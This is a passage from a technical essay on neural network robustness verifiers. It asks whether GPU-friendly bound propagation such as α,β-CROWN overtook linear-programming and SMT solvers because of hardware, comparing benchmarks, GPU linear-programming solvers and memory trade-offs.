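Competition teams, who work with shorter time limits and some much larger networks, clearly think the GPU is worth having. Ladner and colleagues list the GPU machine for all top eight tools in 2026. One of these, PyRAT, came third without a GPU in 2025 and third again after its developers switched to the GPU machine.

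### Whether solvers were worse on their merits

The CPU rows of the table are evidence against this premise, because they suggest that solvers do worse than propagation even on a processor that favours neither. With the same core and the same hour, VeriNet solved five times as many MNIST problems as BaBSB, an early linear-programming verifier by Bunel and colleagues, and 1.8 times as many as Marabou. But nnenum, which also calls a solver, nearly matched VeriNet on MNIST.

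According to *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), one linear program took about 1.1 seconds to solve on the Base network, 4.9 on Wide and 9.6 on Deep. Wide and Deep have only about twice as many ReLUs as Base, so solving time rises much faster than the number of ReLUs. Choosing a split with a small neural network took 0.02 to 0.08 seconds, so a verifier of this kind spends nearly all its time solving linear programs.

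However, solvers still do better on some problems. König and colleagues mainly found that the leading verifiers complement one another more than any one dominates. With a full hour on the GPU, α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST problems, but at least one of the other two GPU verifiers also solved each of them. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB alone solved 250 problems.

Marabou complements the GPU tools in the same way. König and colleagues repeated the joint comparison with nine values of ε. On the MNIST networks, Marabou accounted for 44% of the problems that only one verifier solved and α,β-CROWN for 3%, although α,β-CROWN solved twice as many problems overall. That 44% represents a modest number of problems. Marabou was the only CPU verifier to solve 784 of the 22,500 problems, and adding GPU verifiers can only lower that number. Among the CPU tools, Marabou did best at large ε, probably because more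 neurons are then unstable and propagated bounds are looser.

König and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 competition and got a different result for the GPU tools, with α,β-CROWN dominating the rest. They attributed this to the competition's narrower set of networks, 17 compared with 79 in their own study. The teams' tuning may also have mattered. Even so, on convolutional and residual networks, Marabou solved 36 problems that no other tool solved, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN. In total, α,β-CROWN solved 312 problems and Marabou solved 122.

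So the kind of verifier that propagation replaced looks worse, although solvers were not worse everywhere. On both datasets, every problem that BaBSB solved was also solved by at least one other verifier.

Part of the solver tradition also survived in the GPU tools. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes NeuralSAT, which keeps the search method of SMT solvers. This includes clause learning, in which the program records a combination of splits that led to a contradiction and avoids it for the rest of the run. NeuralSAT replaces linear programs with propagation as the main source of bounds, and uses a GPU for large benchmarks.

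### Whether the cost of tools held solvers back

The premise about cost would fail if someone built a good solver for the GPU and it still lost to propagation. The next section covers attempts to build one. There is also evidence that a lack of engineering held back CPU tools in general. On CIFAR-10, each of the five CPU verifiers failed on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 problems because of errors other than running out of time or memory. König and colleagues trace most of these errors to network structures that the tools couldn't process, or to undefined errors. They ran the CPU tools through a common interface, whose version of VeriNet lags behind the original. These failures are weak evidence about the underlying methods, and they affected VeriNet and Neurify as well as the solver-based tools.

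In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well machine-learning software moves between chips. They took a sample of PyTorch functions and ran each one's own tests on a GPU and a TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the functions failed at least some tests. Of the functions they could time on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. A simplex solver would be much harder to port, since these were ordinary machine-learning functions and the TPU was built for machine learning.

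In principle, researchers can change the hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Verifier developers are probably too small a market to persuade manufacturers this way, so they had to work with existing GPUs.

But solvers were not short of resources in general. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi are mature products, and some researchers had a great deal of hardware to run solvers on. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues, who proved that tuned slopes can match the linear program, needed about 100,000 linear programs for a network with 10,000 neurons and ten images. At ten seconds each, one machine would take 11 days per network, so they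 used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes, which could finish a network in under 20 minutes if the work divided perfectly. The solver approach therefore scaled across machines, but few users could afford that much hardware.

Writing a verifier also takes less effort than it used to. A two-person team built vibecheck, which placed second in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines propagation, zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver with branch and bound on a GPU. If programming effort had been the main obstacle for solvers, easier programming should bring more of them back. There is little sign of this in the 2026 results, but one competition is weak evidence.

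### A verifier's input is itself a neural network

Some would object to the word "lottery" even if solvers had been unlucky in their tools, on the grounds that bound propagation fits the hardware by construction. In Hooker's main example, chip makers designed GPUs for graphics, and these suited neural networks by chance. A verifier's input, by contrast, is itself a neural network, usually trained on a GPU as a series of matrix products. CROWN computes its bound by multiplying by the same weight matrices in reverse order, so if the network runs fast on a GPU, the bound does too. A simplex solver's pivots make no use of that regular structure.

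A defender of the lottery claim can answer that researchers had already selected the networks for GPUs. On Hooker's account, deep convolutional networks spread because they ran well on GPUs, while capsule networks suffered because they didn't. Verifiers therefore have to handle networks that suit GPUs. The selection is sometimes narrower. Base, Wide and Deep were trained to resist changes of up to 1/255, and GPUPoly's largest speedups came on networks trained with bounds much like its own. Competition participants, most of whom submit tools that run on GPUs, also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track.

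This answer is right about the networks, but it leaves the argument from construction mostly intact. If a different chip had won and most researchers now trained capsule networks on it, a verifier that repeated the operations of a capsule network would suit that chip for the same reason that CROWN suits a GPU. Its bounds might be much looser, though. Two straight lines enclose a ReLU fairly closely, and the steps that route signals through a capsule network could be harder to enclose. So the selection of networks may have helped propagation by making its bounds tighter as well as quick to compute.

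The selection of benchmarks has become broader since 2021, but a propagation-based tool still won in 2026. In their overview of 25 benchmarks for that year, Ladner and colleagues label only five as image classification, though several others also process images. The rest include controllers, a power system, malware detection and logic formulas written as networks.

Propagation can also succeed on problems that don't involve a neural network. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to nonlinear programs, which minimise a formula subject to constraints that may contain products, logarithms or trigonometric functions. Several of them also work on α,β-CROWN. With 180 seconds per problem, their GPU solver solved 421 of 505 standard test problems and Gurobi solved 401. GEAR solved 38 that Gurobi missed and missed 18 that Gurobi solved.

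These problems lack a neural network's large weight matrices, so the argument from construction can't explain the result. GEAR is fast mainly because it bounds thousands of subproblems at once, which works for any formula that a program can write as a graph of operations. Zhou and colleagues say that their bound on each subproblem is looser than a full linear program's, and that trading tightness for speed helps on highly nonlinear problems with few or moderately many variables, but not on large structured models.

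### Winner, date or margin

People who call the shift a hardware lottery may mean that the tools determined which approach won, that they affected only when it won, or that they only increased its lead.

If propagation overtook solvers because of GPUs and PyTorch, solvers would still lead without them. The single-core results are strong evidence against that explanation for image networks. It remains plausible for some small networks, where developers still use mixed-integer solvers, and for problems like the ones that only Marabou solved. A GPU solver that overtook propagation would make it plausible more generally.

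If the tools affected only the timing, propagation would have displaced the solvers anyway, but later. Saphra and colleagues describe a case like this in machine translation. Researchers built a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but the idea was not widely adopted for almost a decade. After more powerful GPUs arrived, neural systems came to dominate the field's annual contests within about two years. The history of verifiers looks similar. CROWN dates from 2018, but propagation displaced the solvers only after work on certified training had produced the GPU code.

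A hardware lottery can even be useful. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that a good match with existing hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already work, at the risk of locking in one that is merely convenient. Nobody can say how long verifiers would have been delayed without that match, but the delay may have been short, since VeriNet and Neurify show that propagation could beat a linear-programming verifier on one CPU core.

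If the tools only widened propagation's lead, it would have won at about the same time without them, but by less. This fits the results on Base, Wide and Deep, but the size of the lead matters more on larger networks. On CIFAR-100, Luna's first bounds on a CPU took nearly half the time that the competition allows for the whole proof. Under that limit, a verifier that is five or ten times faster can finish proofs that a slower one has to abandon.

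## Whether solvers could have used the same hardware

The simplex method is poorly suited to GPUs, but it is only one way to solve a linear program. By the time Wang and colleagues published β-CROWN in 2021, another group was solving the triangle relaxation on a GPU, and general-purpose GPU solvers followed a few years later.

### Solving the linear program layer by layer

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, solve the same linear program as BaBSR by Lagrangian decomposition, the method behind BDD+ and BaDNB. They presented an earlier version in 2020. The layers in this program depend on each other only because one layer's output is the next layer's input. The method makes two copies of every hidden neuron's input, one for the linear layer that produces it and one for the ReLU that receives it.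 It no longer requires the copies to be equal, and instead adds to f the difference between them, multiplied by a separate ρ for each neuron. This splits the network into small problems, one per layer, that share no variables.

In the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the resulting lower bound is

min(−ρ₁, 0, 1 + ρ₁) + min(−ρ₂, 0, ρ₂ − 1) − |ρ₁ + ρ₂|.

Each "min" belongs to one ReLU. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so the program only has to compare the function's values at inputs of −1, 0 and 1. The last term is the minimum over the input box. With ρ₁ = −0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.5, the bound is −0.5, the same as the linear program's. Any multipliers give a valid lower bound, so the program can stop at any step.

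This method suits a GPU well because comparing three corners is the same operation for every neuron, and the rest of the work is forward and backward passes through the network. De Palma and colleagues wrote it in PyTorch, which let them use its fast code for convolutional layers, whereas a standard solver usually treats such a layer as a general matrix. They could solve several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU. The method doesn't need automatic differentiation, because the gradient for each multiplier is the difference between the neuron's two copies.

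Its weakness is that it needs many steps. Suppose the program starts at ρ₁ = −0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.4 and moves by 0.1 times the gradient. The bound goes from −1.1 to −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6, and then alternates between −0.9 and −0.6. The gradient doesn't shrink near the best point, because the lowest corner jumps from one end of the triangle to the other. The two multipliers also have to move together, but each update uses only its own neuron's copies. Smaller steps would get closer to −0.5 but take longer. Deep networks add a further delay, because changing one layer's multipliers affects only the problems on either side of it.

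Propagation mostly avoids this because it calculates each layer's multipliers from those of the layer after it. In the small network, CROWN's bound with slope α corresponds to ρ₁ = −α and ρ₂ = 0.5, so the second multiplier is right from the start and only the slope needs tuning. De Palma and colleagues use this connection to start their search from CROWN's bound, and start each later subproblem from its parent's multipliers. Their best solver also penalises the squared difference between the copies, which makes the problem smoother. It still used 100 steps per bound, while β-CROWN used 20.

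The experiments tested the solver by changing only the source of the bounds within BaBSR. Gurobi solved different subproblems in parallel on six CPU cores, while the other two methods ran on an Nvidia Titan Xp GPU. Each property had a one-hour limit, and a timeout counted as 3,600 seconds.

| Source of the bounds | Base: time (s) | Base: subproblems | Base: timeouts | Wide: time (s) | Wide: timeouts | Deep: time (s) | Deep: timeouts |
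|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, on the CPU | 1,352 | 7,014 | 25% | 1,237 | 17% | 783 | 7% |
| Propagation with fixed slopes, on the GPU | 2,418 | 725,628 | 66% | 3,043 | 84% | 2,055 | 53% |
| Lagrangian decomposition, on the GPU | 809 | 166,478 | 20% | 499 | 10% | 207 | 3% |

With timeouts subtracted as before, decomposition took about 111 seconds per solved property on Base, 154 on Wide and 102 on Deep. Gurobi took 603, 752 and 571 seconds, about five times as long on every network, and solved fewer properties. So a solver for the triangle relaxation did benefit from a GPU, even though it stopped before reaching the exact minimum and its looser bounds made it explore 24 times as many subproblems on Base. Propagation with fixed slopes did much worse than Gurobi even with a GPU, which agrees with the ablation by Xu and colleagues.

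Gurobi couldn't trade tightness for speed in the same way. When De Palma and colleagues limited it to the time their own solver took for 400 steps, its bounds became much looser but its running time hardly fell, because each simplex step takes so long.

### How close decomposition came to β-CROWN

The full verifier, BaDNB, was faster still, and much of the gain came from changes that would also help a solver on a CPU. The FSB splitting rule cut the average time on Base from 822 to 546 seconds. In a separate test, replacing the hidden-layer limits with tighter ones from CROWN, computed once at the start, cut it from 527 to 329 seconds. Adjusting the number of steps during the search reduced it further, to 309 seconds.

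De Palma and colleagues report using propagation to compute up to 45,000 bounds on hidden neurons at once. They used decomposition only to bound the output f, because running it for every hidden neuron in every subproblem would have taken too long. Even this GPU solver therefore relied on propagation for most of its bounds.

β-CROWN was faster than BaDNB. Without the timeouts, BaDNB took about 6 times as long on Base, 3.5 times on Wide and 1.8 times on Deep. However, β-CROWN ran on an RTX 3090, a newer card with roughly three times the Titan Xp's peak arithmetic speed. The difference in cards might explain most of the gap on Wide and all of it on Deep, though probably not the gap on Base.

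Decomposition was well ahead of Gurobi in De Palma and colleagues' tests on two larger CIFAR-10 networks. On the network with 16,643 ReLUs, BaDNB, which uses decomposition, timed out on 5% of the properties, and BaBSR with Gurobi timed out on 26%. On the network with 49,411 ReLUs, the figures were 14% and 36%.

### A tighter relaxation with the same tools

SDP-FO also had a GPU and automatic differentiation, and it did far worse than propagation. It uses a different exact description of the ReLU:

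y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The last equation forces y to be either 0 or z, but it contains products of variables, so a linear program can't include it. A semidefinite relaxation puts the products of all pairs of neurons into a matrix and treats the entries as new variables. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, so the square of any weighted sum of the neurons, computed from these variables, is never negative. This links neurons that the triangle relaxation treats separately, so it can give much tighter bounds, although on the small network it also gives −0.5.

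For a network with 6,000 ReLUs, the matrix in the semidefinite relaxation has about 36 million entries. Standard semidefinite solvers have to store and factorise matrices of this size. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) introduced SDP-FO to avoid this. SDP-FO works on the dual problem, so it has a valid bound after every gradient step. It never stores the matrix because it needs only matrix-vector products, which it computes with forward and backward passes through the network.

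SDP-FO remained slow even with the memory problem solved. An image with ten possible labels needs nine bounds, which would take about 27 hours at SDP-FO's average of 178 minutes per bound. Wang and colleagues report times of more than 20 hours on networks where β-CROWN took seconds, and β-CROWN usually proved more images robust. Each bound in SDP-FO needs many steps, and each step estimates the smallest eigenvalue of the large matrix, which takes many passes through the network. The tighter relaxation helps only if the solver gets close to the optimum in the time available. So even with the same hardware and software, the choice of algorithm changed the running time by several orders of magnitude.

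### General linear-programming solvers on a GPU

Lagrangian decomposition and SDP-FO work only on neural networks. Developers who wanted to keep using a general linear programming solver had no competitive GPU version in 2020. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) describes how this changed.

Most of the new solvers use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG). Suppose the problem is to minimise c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The method keeps a current solution x and a vector y with one multiplier for each constraint. In each round it computes

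x′ = max(0, x + η(Aᵀy − c))

y′ = y + σ(b − A(2x′ − x)),

where η and σ are step sizes. The update to x lowers the cost, taking account of the multipliers, and the update to y changes the multipliers of the constraints that x violates. The expression 2x′ − x looks slightly ahead of the new solution. Lu and Yang show why this matters on a tiny problem whose only solution is x = 3 with y = 0. If both updates use the old values, with step sizes of 0.2, each round moves the program about 2% further from the solution. With the look-ahead, it gets about 2% closer per round on average.

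At that rate, each further correct digit takes about 110 rounds. Step sizes of 1 would solve this problem in two rounds, but a large linear program has constraints of very different scales, and the steps have to be small enough for all of them. PDHG therefore often finds a rough answer quickly but takes much longer to reach an accurate one.

Each round consists almost entirely of two products, one with A and one with its transpose. Lu and Yang timed such products on 383 problems from MIPLIB, a standard collection of optimisation problems. The GPU was faster than the CPU on most of them, and more than 100 times as fast on some of the largest. They also timed the matrix factorisations needed by interior-point methods, the main alternative to simplex in commercial solvers, which move through the inside of the feasible region instead of along its edges. One type of factorisation had a smaller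 speedup that varied with the problem, and the other had almost none on average. On typical problems of about 5 MB, the factorisations took 240 to 480 MB of extra memory, while the matrix products took less than 1 MB. So interior-point methods, like simplex, are hard to speed up with GPUs.

PDHG itself is older than neural network verification. The paper by Chambolle and Pock that solver developers usually cite dates from 2011. Its use as a practical linear-programming solver is more recent:

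| Date | Solver |
|---|---|
| 2021 | PDLP, a research program for CPUs |
| 2022 | A faster CPU version in Google's OR-Tools |
| November 2023 | cuPDLP, the GPU version |
| February to April 2024 | GPU versions in COPT and Nvidia's cuOpt, and related code in the solvers HiGHS and Xpress |
| October 2024 | Gurobi announces that it will add the method |
| December 2024 | MPAX, which runs in the JAX library and supports automatic differentiation and batches |

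Moving PDLP from CPUs to GPUs required little new mathematics. According to *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026), PDLP and cuPDLP differ technically only in their restart and stopping rules, and the restart rule changed because PDLP's used a sequential procedure poorly suited to GPUs. The slow arrival of GPU solvers like cuPDLP is therefore good evidence for the lottery claim. Developers could have written such a solver before 2020, but most specialists thought its methods could not give accurate enough answers.

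### What a verifier would need from them

A verifier needs less accuracy from a solver than most users do. It needs only the sign of the minimum, and it can turn rough multipliers into a valid bound because every variable in its linear program has a finite range. *H-PDLP* (2026), a GPU solver, is competitive with other CPU and GPU solvers on standard benchmarks. Its remaining gaps are mostly at strict accuracy, so they matter less for verification.

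In the small network, the best multipliers are 0.5 for the constraint y₁ ≥ x and 1 for the constraint y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2, which give a bound of −0.5. Suppose a solver stops early with multipliers of 0.4 and 0.9. The program can add up the constraints with those weights and then set x, y₁ and y₂ to whichever ends of their ranges give the lowest value. The resulting bound is −0.6, which is looser but still sound, apart from rounding error.

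Starting from the parent's solution is harder. PDHG can reuse the parent's x and y, much as the simplex method reuses the parent's final corner, but solvers usually simplify each linear program first by removing redundant variables and rescaling the rest. A parent and child may then have different variables, so the solver must translate the parent's solution before using it. Decomposition avoids this because every subproblem has the same layers and multipliers.

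GPU solvers became fast on single linear programs before they could solve batches efficiently. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) presents a method for solving many linear programs at once on a GPU, and describes earlier approaches as copying data for each problem and failing to use the GPU fully. cuOpt now solves batches on the GPU when it compares possible splits and when it tightens the bounds on variables, a task for which Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes in 2019. But according to *B3-PWL* (Guan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), cuOpt still solves the linear programs of the main search tree on a CPU with the simplex method.

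Guan and colleagues moved those linear programs to the GPU as well. Their solver extends *cuPDLPx* (2025), a faster successor to cuPDLP, and handles problems that contain piecewise-linear functions. They had to write their own code to multiply many sparse matrices of different shapes, because Nvidia's standard library had none. On 43 test problems, the solver was on average 9.25 times as fast as cuOpt. Kaidi Xu, who was lead author on the Fast-and-Complete paper, is on the team.

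A ReLU is a piecewise-linear function with breakpoints at l, 0 and u, so this solver's format could represent a neural network, and the solver would relax each neuron to the usual triangle. A network would even be easier to batch than many of these problems. If the verifier keeps the bounds on the hidden neurons that it computed at the start, a split changes only the ranges of some variables and constraints, so every subproblem can share one matrix.

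No published verifier appears to use one of these solvers. The two best tools of 2025, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both listed Gurobi licences. Guan and colleagues argue that verifiers could do without solving linear programs exactly, because the layers of a network allow propagation to compute bounds directly and a loose bound is often enough to discard a subproblem. A general optimiser has to find the exact minimum, so it can't rely on loose bounds in the same way.

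### Keeping the search of a logic solver

NeuralSAT combines the clause learning of SMT solvers with propagated bounds. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* shows how the method works on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, where the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 0.

NeuralSAT looks for an input that violates the property. Its first upper bound on the output is 1, so a violation might exist. It guesses that the second neuron is off, and the bound falls to −1. This rules out a violation with that neuron off, so NeuralSAT records that the neuron must be on in any violation. The first neuron's input is then at least 0.5, so that neuron must be on too, and NeuralSAT doesn't need to split it. No violation is possible with both neurons on, so the property holds.

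Clause learning, combined with restarts that keep the learned clauses, let NeuralSAT solve 53% more problems on a hard benchmark. But the method follows one search path at a time, and each guess depends on the result of the last. It therefore computes bounds in batches of one, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity.

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed this in a successor called VeriStable, described in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. When it splits a neuron, it keeps both cases and processes many partial assignments in parallel, so it doesn't have to backtrack after a wrong guess. However, a clause learned from one case can't help the others in the same round. VeriStable also uses linear programs to find neurons that earlier splits have already fixed as on or off. It solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, though the gain comes from both the parallel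 search and the other improvements.

VeriStable runs its parallel search on several CPU cores, and neither program moves the logical reasoning to a GPU. That reasoning follows chains of implications through scattered data, which GPUs handle poorly, and moving it may save little time anyway. In De Palma and colleagues' tests, choosing the splits took negligible time compared with computing the bounds. SMT-style verifiers were slow mostly because they solved linear programs, and bound propagation could replace most of those without changing the logic.

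### Cutting planes from a solver on the CPU

Mixed-integer solvers are also good at finding cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude some of the relaxation's false behaviours but none of the network's real ones. For example, suppose a verifier has shown that no violation exists with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. If δ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the constraint δ₁ ≤ δ₂ excludes this case from the rest of the search. A learned clause can become a linear constraint in the same way.

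α,β-CROWN includes such constraints in its propagated bounds through a method called GCP-CROWN, which gives each one a multiplier, much as β does for a split. A mixed-integer solver can look for the cuts on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues list a newer cutting-plane method, BICCOS, among the tool's components as well, and note that α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence only for certain benchmarks. Its developers thus kept the solver for jobs where it is better than propagation, and didn't need to move it to the GPU, since the CPU would otherwise have been mostly idle.

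### Which obstacles came from the algorithms

The simplex method suits GPUs poorly because of the algorithm itself, so better software can't fix the problem. Interior-point methods have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they spend much of their time on factorisations and on sequential steps around them. Clause learning also has a sequential core, but VeriStable shows that a verifier can make it less sequential.

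De Palma and colleagues solved the linear program on a GPU with ordinary PyTorch operations, a few months before or after the first propagation-based complete verifier. The obstacle was a lack of general software. Developers without the time to write a custom solver had no GPU linear-programming package until late 2023 and little support for batches until 2026, while PyTorch had for years provided everything that propagation needed.

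Propagation would probably still have won on image networks even if GPU software for linear programming had come earlier. With the same hidden limits, a perfect linear-programming solver can at best match the bound of fully tuned propagation, so it would have to be faster. Each round of PDHG needs a product with the matrix and one with its transpose, about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. A gradient step on the slopes takes a similar amount of work, but propagation starts from a much better point and has fewer numbers to tune. A general solver also can't use the fast code for convolutions unless someone adds it, and it would still depend on propagation for its hidden limits.

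The case for a general GPU solver is stronger when the constraints don't follow the layers of a network. Bound propagation needs a new derivation for each kind of constraint, as it did for splits in β-CROWN and cuts in GCP-CROWN, but a linear-programming solver accepts any linear constraint as it is. Verifiers that use many cuts, or relaxations that link many neurons, would therefore be a natural place to test the new solvers.

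## What verifiers gave up to fit the GPU

Bound propagation suited a GPU better than the simplex method did, but its developers still had to adapt it. They accepted looser bounds in exchange for larger batches and avoided relaxations that PyTorch couldn't run quickly. Most of them also accepted ordinary rounding, which weakens the verifier's guarantee.

### Filling the batch

A GPU takes about as long to bound one subproblem as to bound several hundred, provided they fit in one batch, so the search that computes the fewest bounds is not always the fastest. Suppose a proof needs ten splits in a row, and after each split the verifier can discard one half immediately. A verifier that splits one neuron at a time computes 20 bounds in ten rounds. One that splits all ten neurons at once computes 1,024 bounds in a single round. The second verifier does about 50 times as much arithmetic, but it finishes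 sooner if the GPU would otherwise have been nearly idle. However, it has to choose all ten neurons before seeing how the first split changes the bounds.

α,β-CROWN appears to work this way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, ran it for exactly ten rounds on a small MNIST network. With a batch size of 4,096, it processed 49,888 subproblems. Even if it had started with nine subproblems, one for each wrong label, halving them for ten rounds would give at most about 18,400. So it must have split several neurons at once in the early rounds.

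The same reasoning favours many loose bounds over a few tight ones. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with two verifiers that use tighter relaxations and don't split neurons. OptC2V relaxes each ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it, and PRIMA adds constraints that link several neurons. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each method proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets. The last column gives the largest share that any verifier could prove, because an attack program found adversarial examples for the other images.

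| Network | Plain CROWN | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% (3 s) | 43.6% (55 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7.0 s) | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1% (21 s) | 77.1% (102 s) | 77.5% (11 s) | 79.3% (3.1 s) | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 35.9% (4 s) | 39.8% (105 s) | 44.6% (13 s) | 46.3% (6.8 s) | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 42.1% (43 s) | no public code | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15.3 s) | 55.0% |

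β-CROWN's relaxation is the loosest of the three, but it proved the most images on every network and took the least time. The times come from different machines, so small differences mean little. On these networks, though, time spent on splitting was clearly worth more than time spent on a tighter relaxation.

### Reusing the limits on hidden neurons

β-CROWN's largest saving comes from reusing its first limits on most hidden neurons in every subproblem.

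The earlier network with an extra layer, h = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and f = −ReLU(h), shows what a verifier loses by not recomputing limits after a split. Tuned propagation gave limits of −0.5 and 0.5 on h and a lower bound of −0.5 on f. If the verifier splits the first neuron but keeps the old limits on h, the bound rises only to −0.25 in each half, so it has to split again. If it recomputes the limits, it finds that h is never positive in either half. The last ReLU is then always off, so f = 0 and the proof is finished.

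In a network this small, recomputing two limits in each half takes about as much work as splitting h. In a larger network with 1,000 unstable hidden neurons, recomputing their lower and upper limits takes 2,000 rows in the batch for every subproblem. The same rows could hold the final bounds for 2,000 subproblems, enough for almost eleven more levels of splitting. Reusing old limits therefore makes sense on a GPU, as long as the looser limits don't add more than about eleven levels to the tree.

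Most solver-based verifiers also kept their limits fixed, so this saving isn't a concession to the GPU alone, although batching makes it more attractive.

### One set of slopes for a whole layer

When β-CROWN does tune the limits on hidden neurons, it gives all the neurons in a layer the same slopes. Suppose two neurons in the second layer receive

h₁ = ReLU(x) + x and h₂ = ReLU(x) − x,

where x reaches the second layer through a neuron that is always on. Replacing the ReLU by its lower line αx gives h₁ ≥ (1 + α)x and h₂ ≥ (α − 1)x, so the lower limits are −(1 + α) and −(1 − α). The best slope for h₁ is 0, which gives −1, and the best slope for h₂ is 1, which gives 0. Both limits are exact. If the two neurons share a slope of 0.5, the limits fall to −1.5 and −0.5. The second neuron now looks unstable although its input is never negative, so the verifier adds a triangle it didn't need.

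In a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, all unstable, separate slopes for each bound on a hidden neuron would take about 2 million numbers per subproblem. Sharing slopes reduces this to 7,680. At four bytes per number, a batch of 4,096 subproblems would need about 126 MB for shared slopes and about 32 GB for separate ones, which is more than many GPUs have. A gradient optimizer such as Adam needs several times more memory than the slopes.

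### The active-set relaxation and masked convolutions

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately from the linear layer before it, which loses information. For example, if y = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b lie between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper side is y ≤ (a + b)/2. At a = 1 and b = 0 this allows y = 0.5, but the true value is 0. The constraints y ≤ a and y ≤ b are also valid, and the second rules out y = 0.5 at this point.

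Each of the new constraints uses only one of the neuron's two inputs. The constraint y ≤ a keeps the weight on a and replaces b by its largest value. A neuron with n inputs has one such constraint for every subset of its inputs, or 2ⁿ, which is too many to use them all when n is large. In a separate 2021 paper, De Palma and colleagues gave a GPU method that keeps a short list of useful constraints, called the active set, and adds to it as it runs.

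To apply a constraint, the program needs a mask that marks which of the neuron's weights to keep. This is easy in a fully connected layer, where the mask is a matrix of the same shape as the weights. It is harder in a convolutional layer, which applies one small block of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. Library routines for convolution are fast because the kernel is the same at every position, but the useful mask differs from neuron to neuron, so the program would need a different kernel at each one. It can instead copy out every neuron's input window and multiply each one separately, but this takes more memory and can't use the fast convolution routines.

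All three networks in the 2020 benchmark are convolutional. The table compares the active-set verifier with two others that use the triangle relaxation. All three verifiers ran on GPUs and chose splits by the BaBSR rule.

| Verifier | Relaxation | Base: time (s) | Base: timeouts | Wide: time (s) | Wide: timeouts | Deep: time (s) | Deep: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD+ (Lagrangian decomposition) | Triangle | 808 | 20% | 506 | 10% | 266 | 4% |
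| Active set | Tighter than the triangle | 382 | 7% | 166 | 3% | 190 | 2% |
| β-CROWN | Triangle, with tuned slopes | 226 | 6% | 118 | 3% | 6.1 | 0% |

Compared with Lagrangian decomposition, the tighter relaxation cut timeouts on Base from 20% to 7%. It solved nearly as many properties as β-CROWN but took much longer on each. With timeouts subtracted as before, it averaged about 140 seconds per solved property on Base, 60 on Wide and 121 on Deep, compared with 11, 11 and 6 for β-CROWN. On Base it explored about 31 branches per second, while β-CROWN explored about 2,250.

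Wang and colleagues say that extra computation and the difficulty of an efficient implementation offset the benefit of the tighter relaxation in most settings. The implementation difficulty would make this a small hardware lottery within bound propagation, in which the triangle won partly because it uses only operations that PyTorch already runs fast. The extra computation would remain with any library. A neuron with a 3 × 3 window over 16 channels has 144 incoming weights, so each mask has 144 entries, while the triangle needs only one slope. A fast masked convolution would have narrowed the gap, but closing it would require making the whole verifier 5 to 20 times as fast.

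Verifiers can handle other tight constraints on the GPU, such as the cutting planes in GCP-CROWN and the multi-neuron constraints in MN-BaB, because developers found a way to express them in the backward pass.

### What each subproblem takes up in memory

A GPU verifier keeps hundreds or thousands of subproblems in memory at once, whereas a solver that explores one branch at a time needs to store only the unfinished branches along its current path.

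For each neuron, a subproblem stores two limits, a slope and a split multiplier. Tuning the slope and multiplier adds a gradient and two Adam running averages for each. That makes ten numbers, or 40 bytes in 32-bit arithmetic. The Base network has 3,172 ReLUs, so one subproblem takes roughly 127 KB and a batch of 4,096 takes roughly 520 MB. Automatic differentiation needs additional memory for its record of each step.

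Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured higher memory use than the rough estimate of 61 KB per subproblem. On an MNIST network named for its six layers of 256 neurons, α,β-CROWN's peak memory was 212 MB with a batch of 512 and 1,537 MB with a batch of 4,096. That is about 0.37 MB for each additional subproblem, six times the estimate. Most of the excess is probably extra slopes, since the program can keep a separate set for each layer whose limits it computes. The weights of the whole network take up only about 1.5 MB.

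About 65,000 subproblems of 0.37 MB each would fit on a card with 24 GB, but larger networks need more memory per subproblem. A medium-sized residual network for CIFAR-100 used 960 MB with a batch of 64, or up to 15 MB per subproblem, so the same card would hold perhaps 1,600. The GPU therefore has room for the fewest subproblems on large networks, where verifiers need the most splits.

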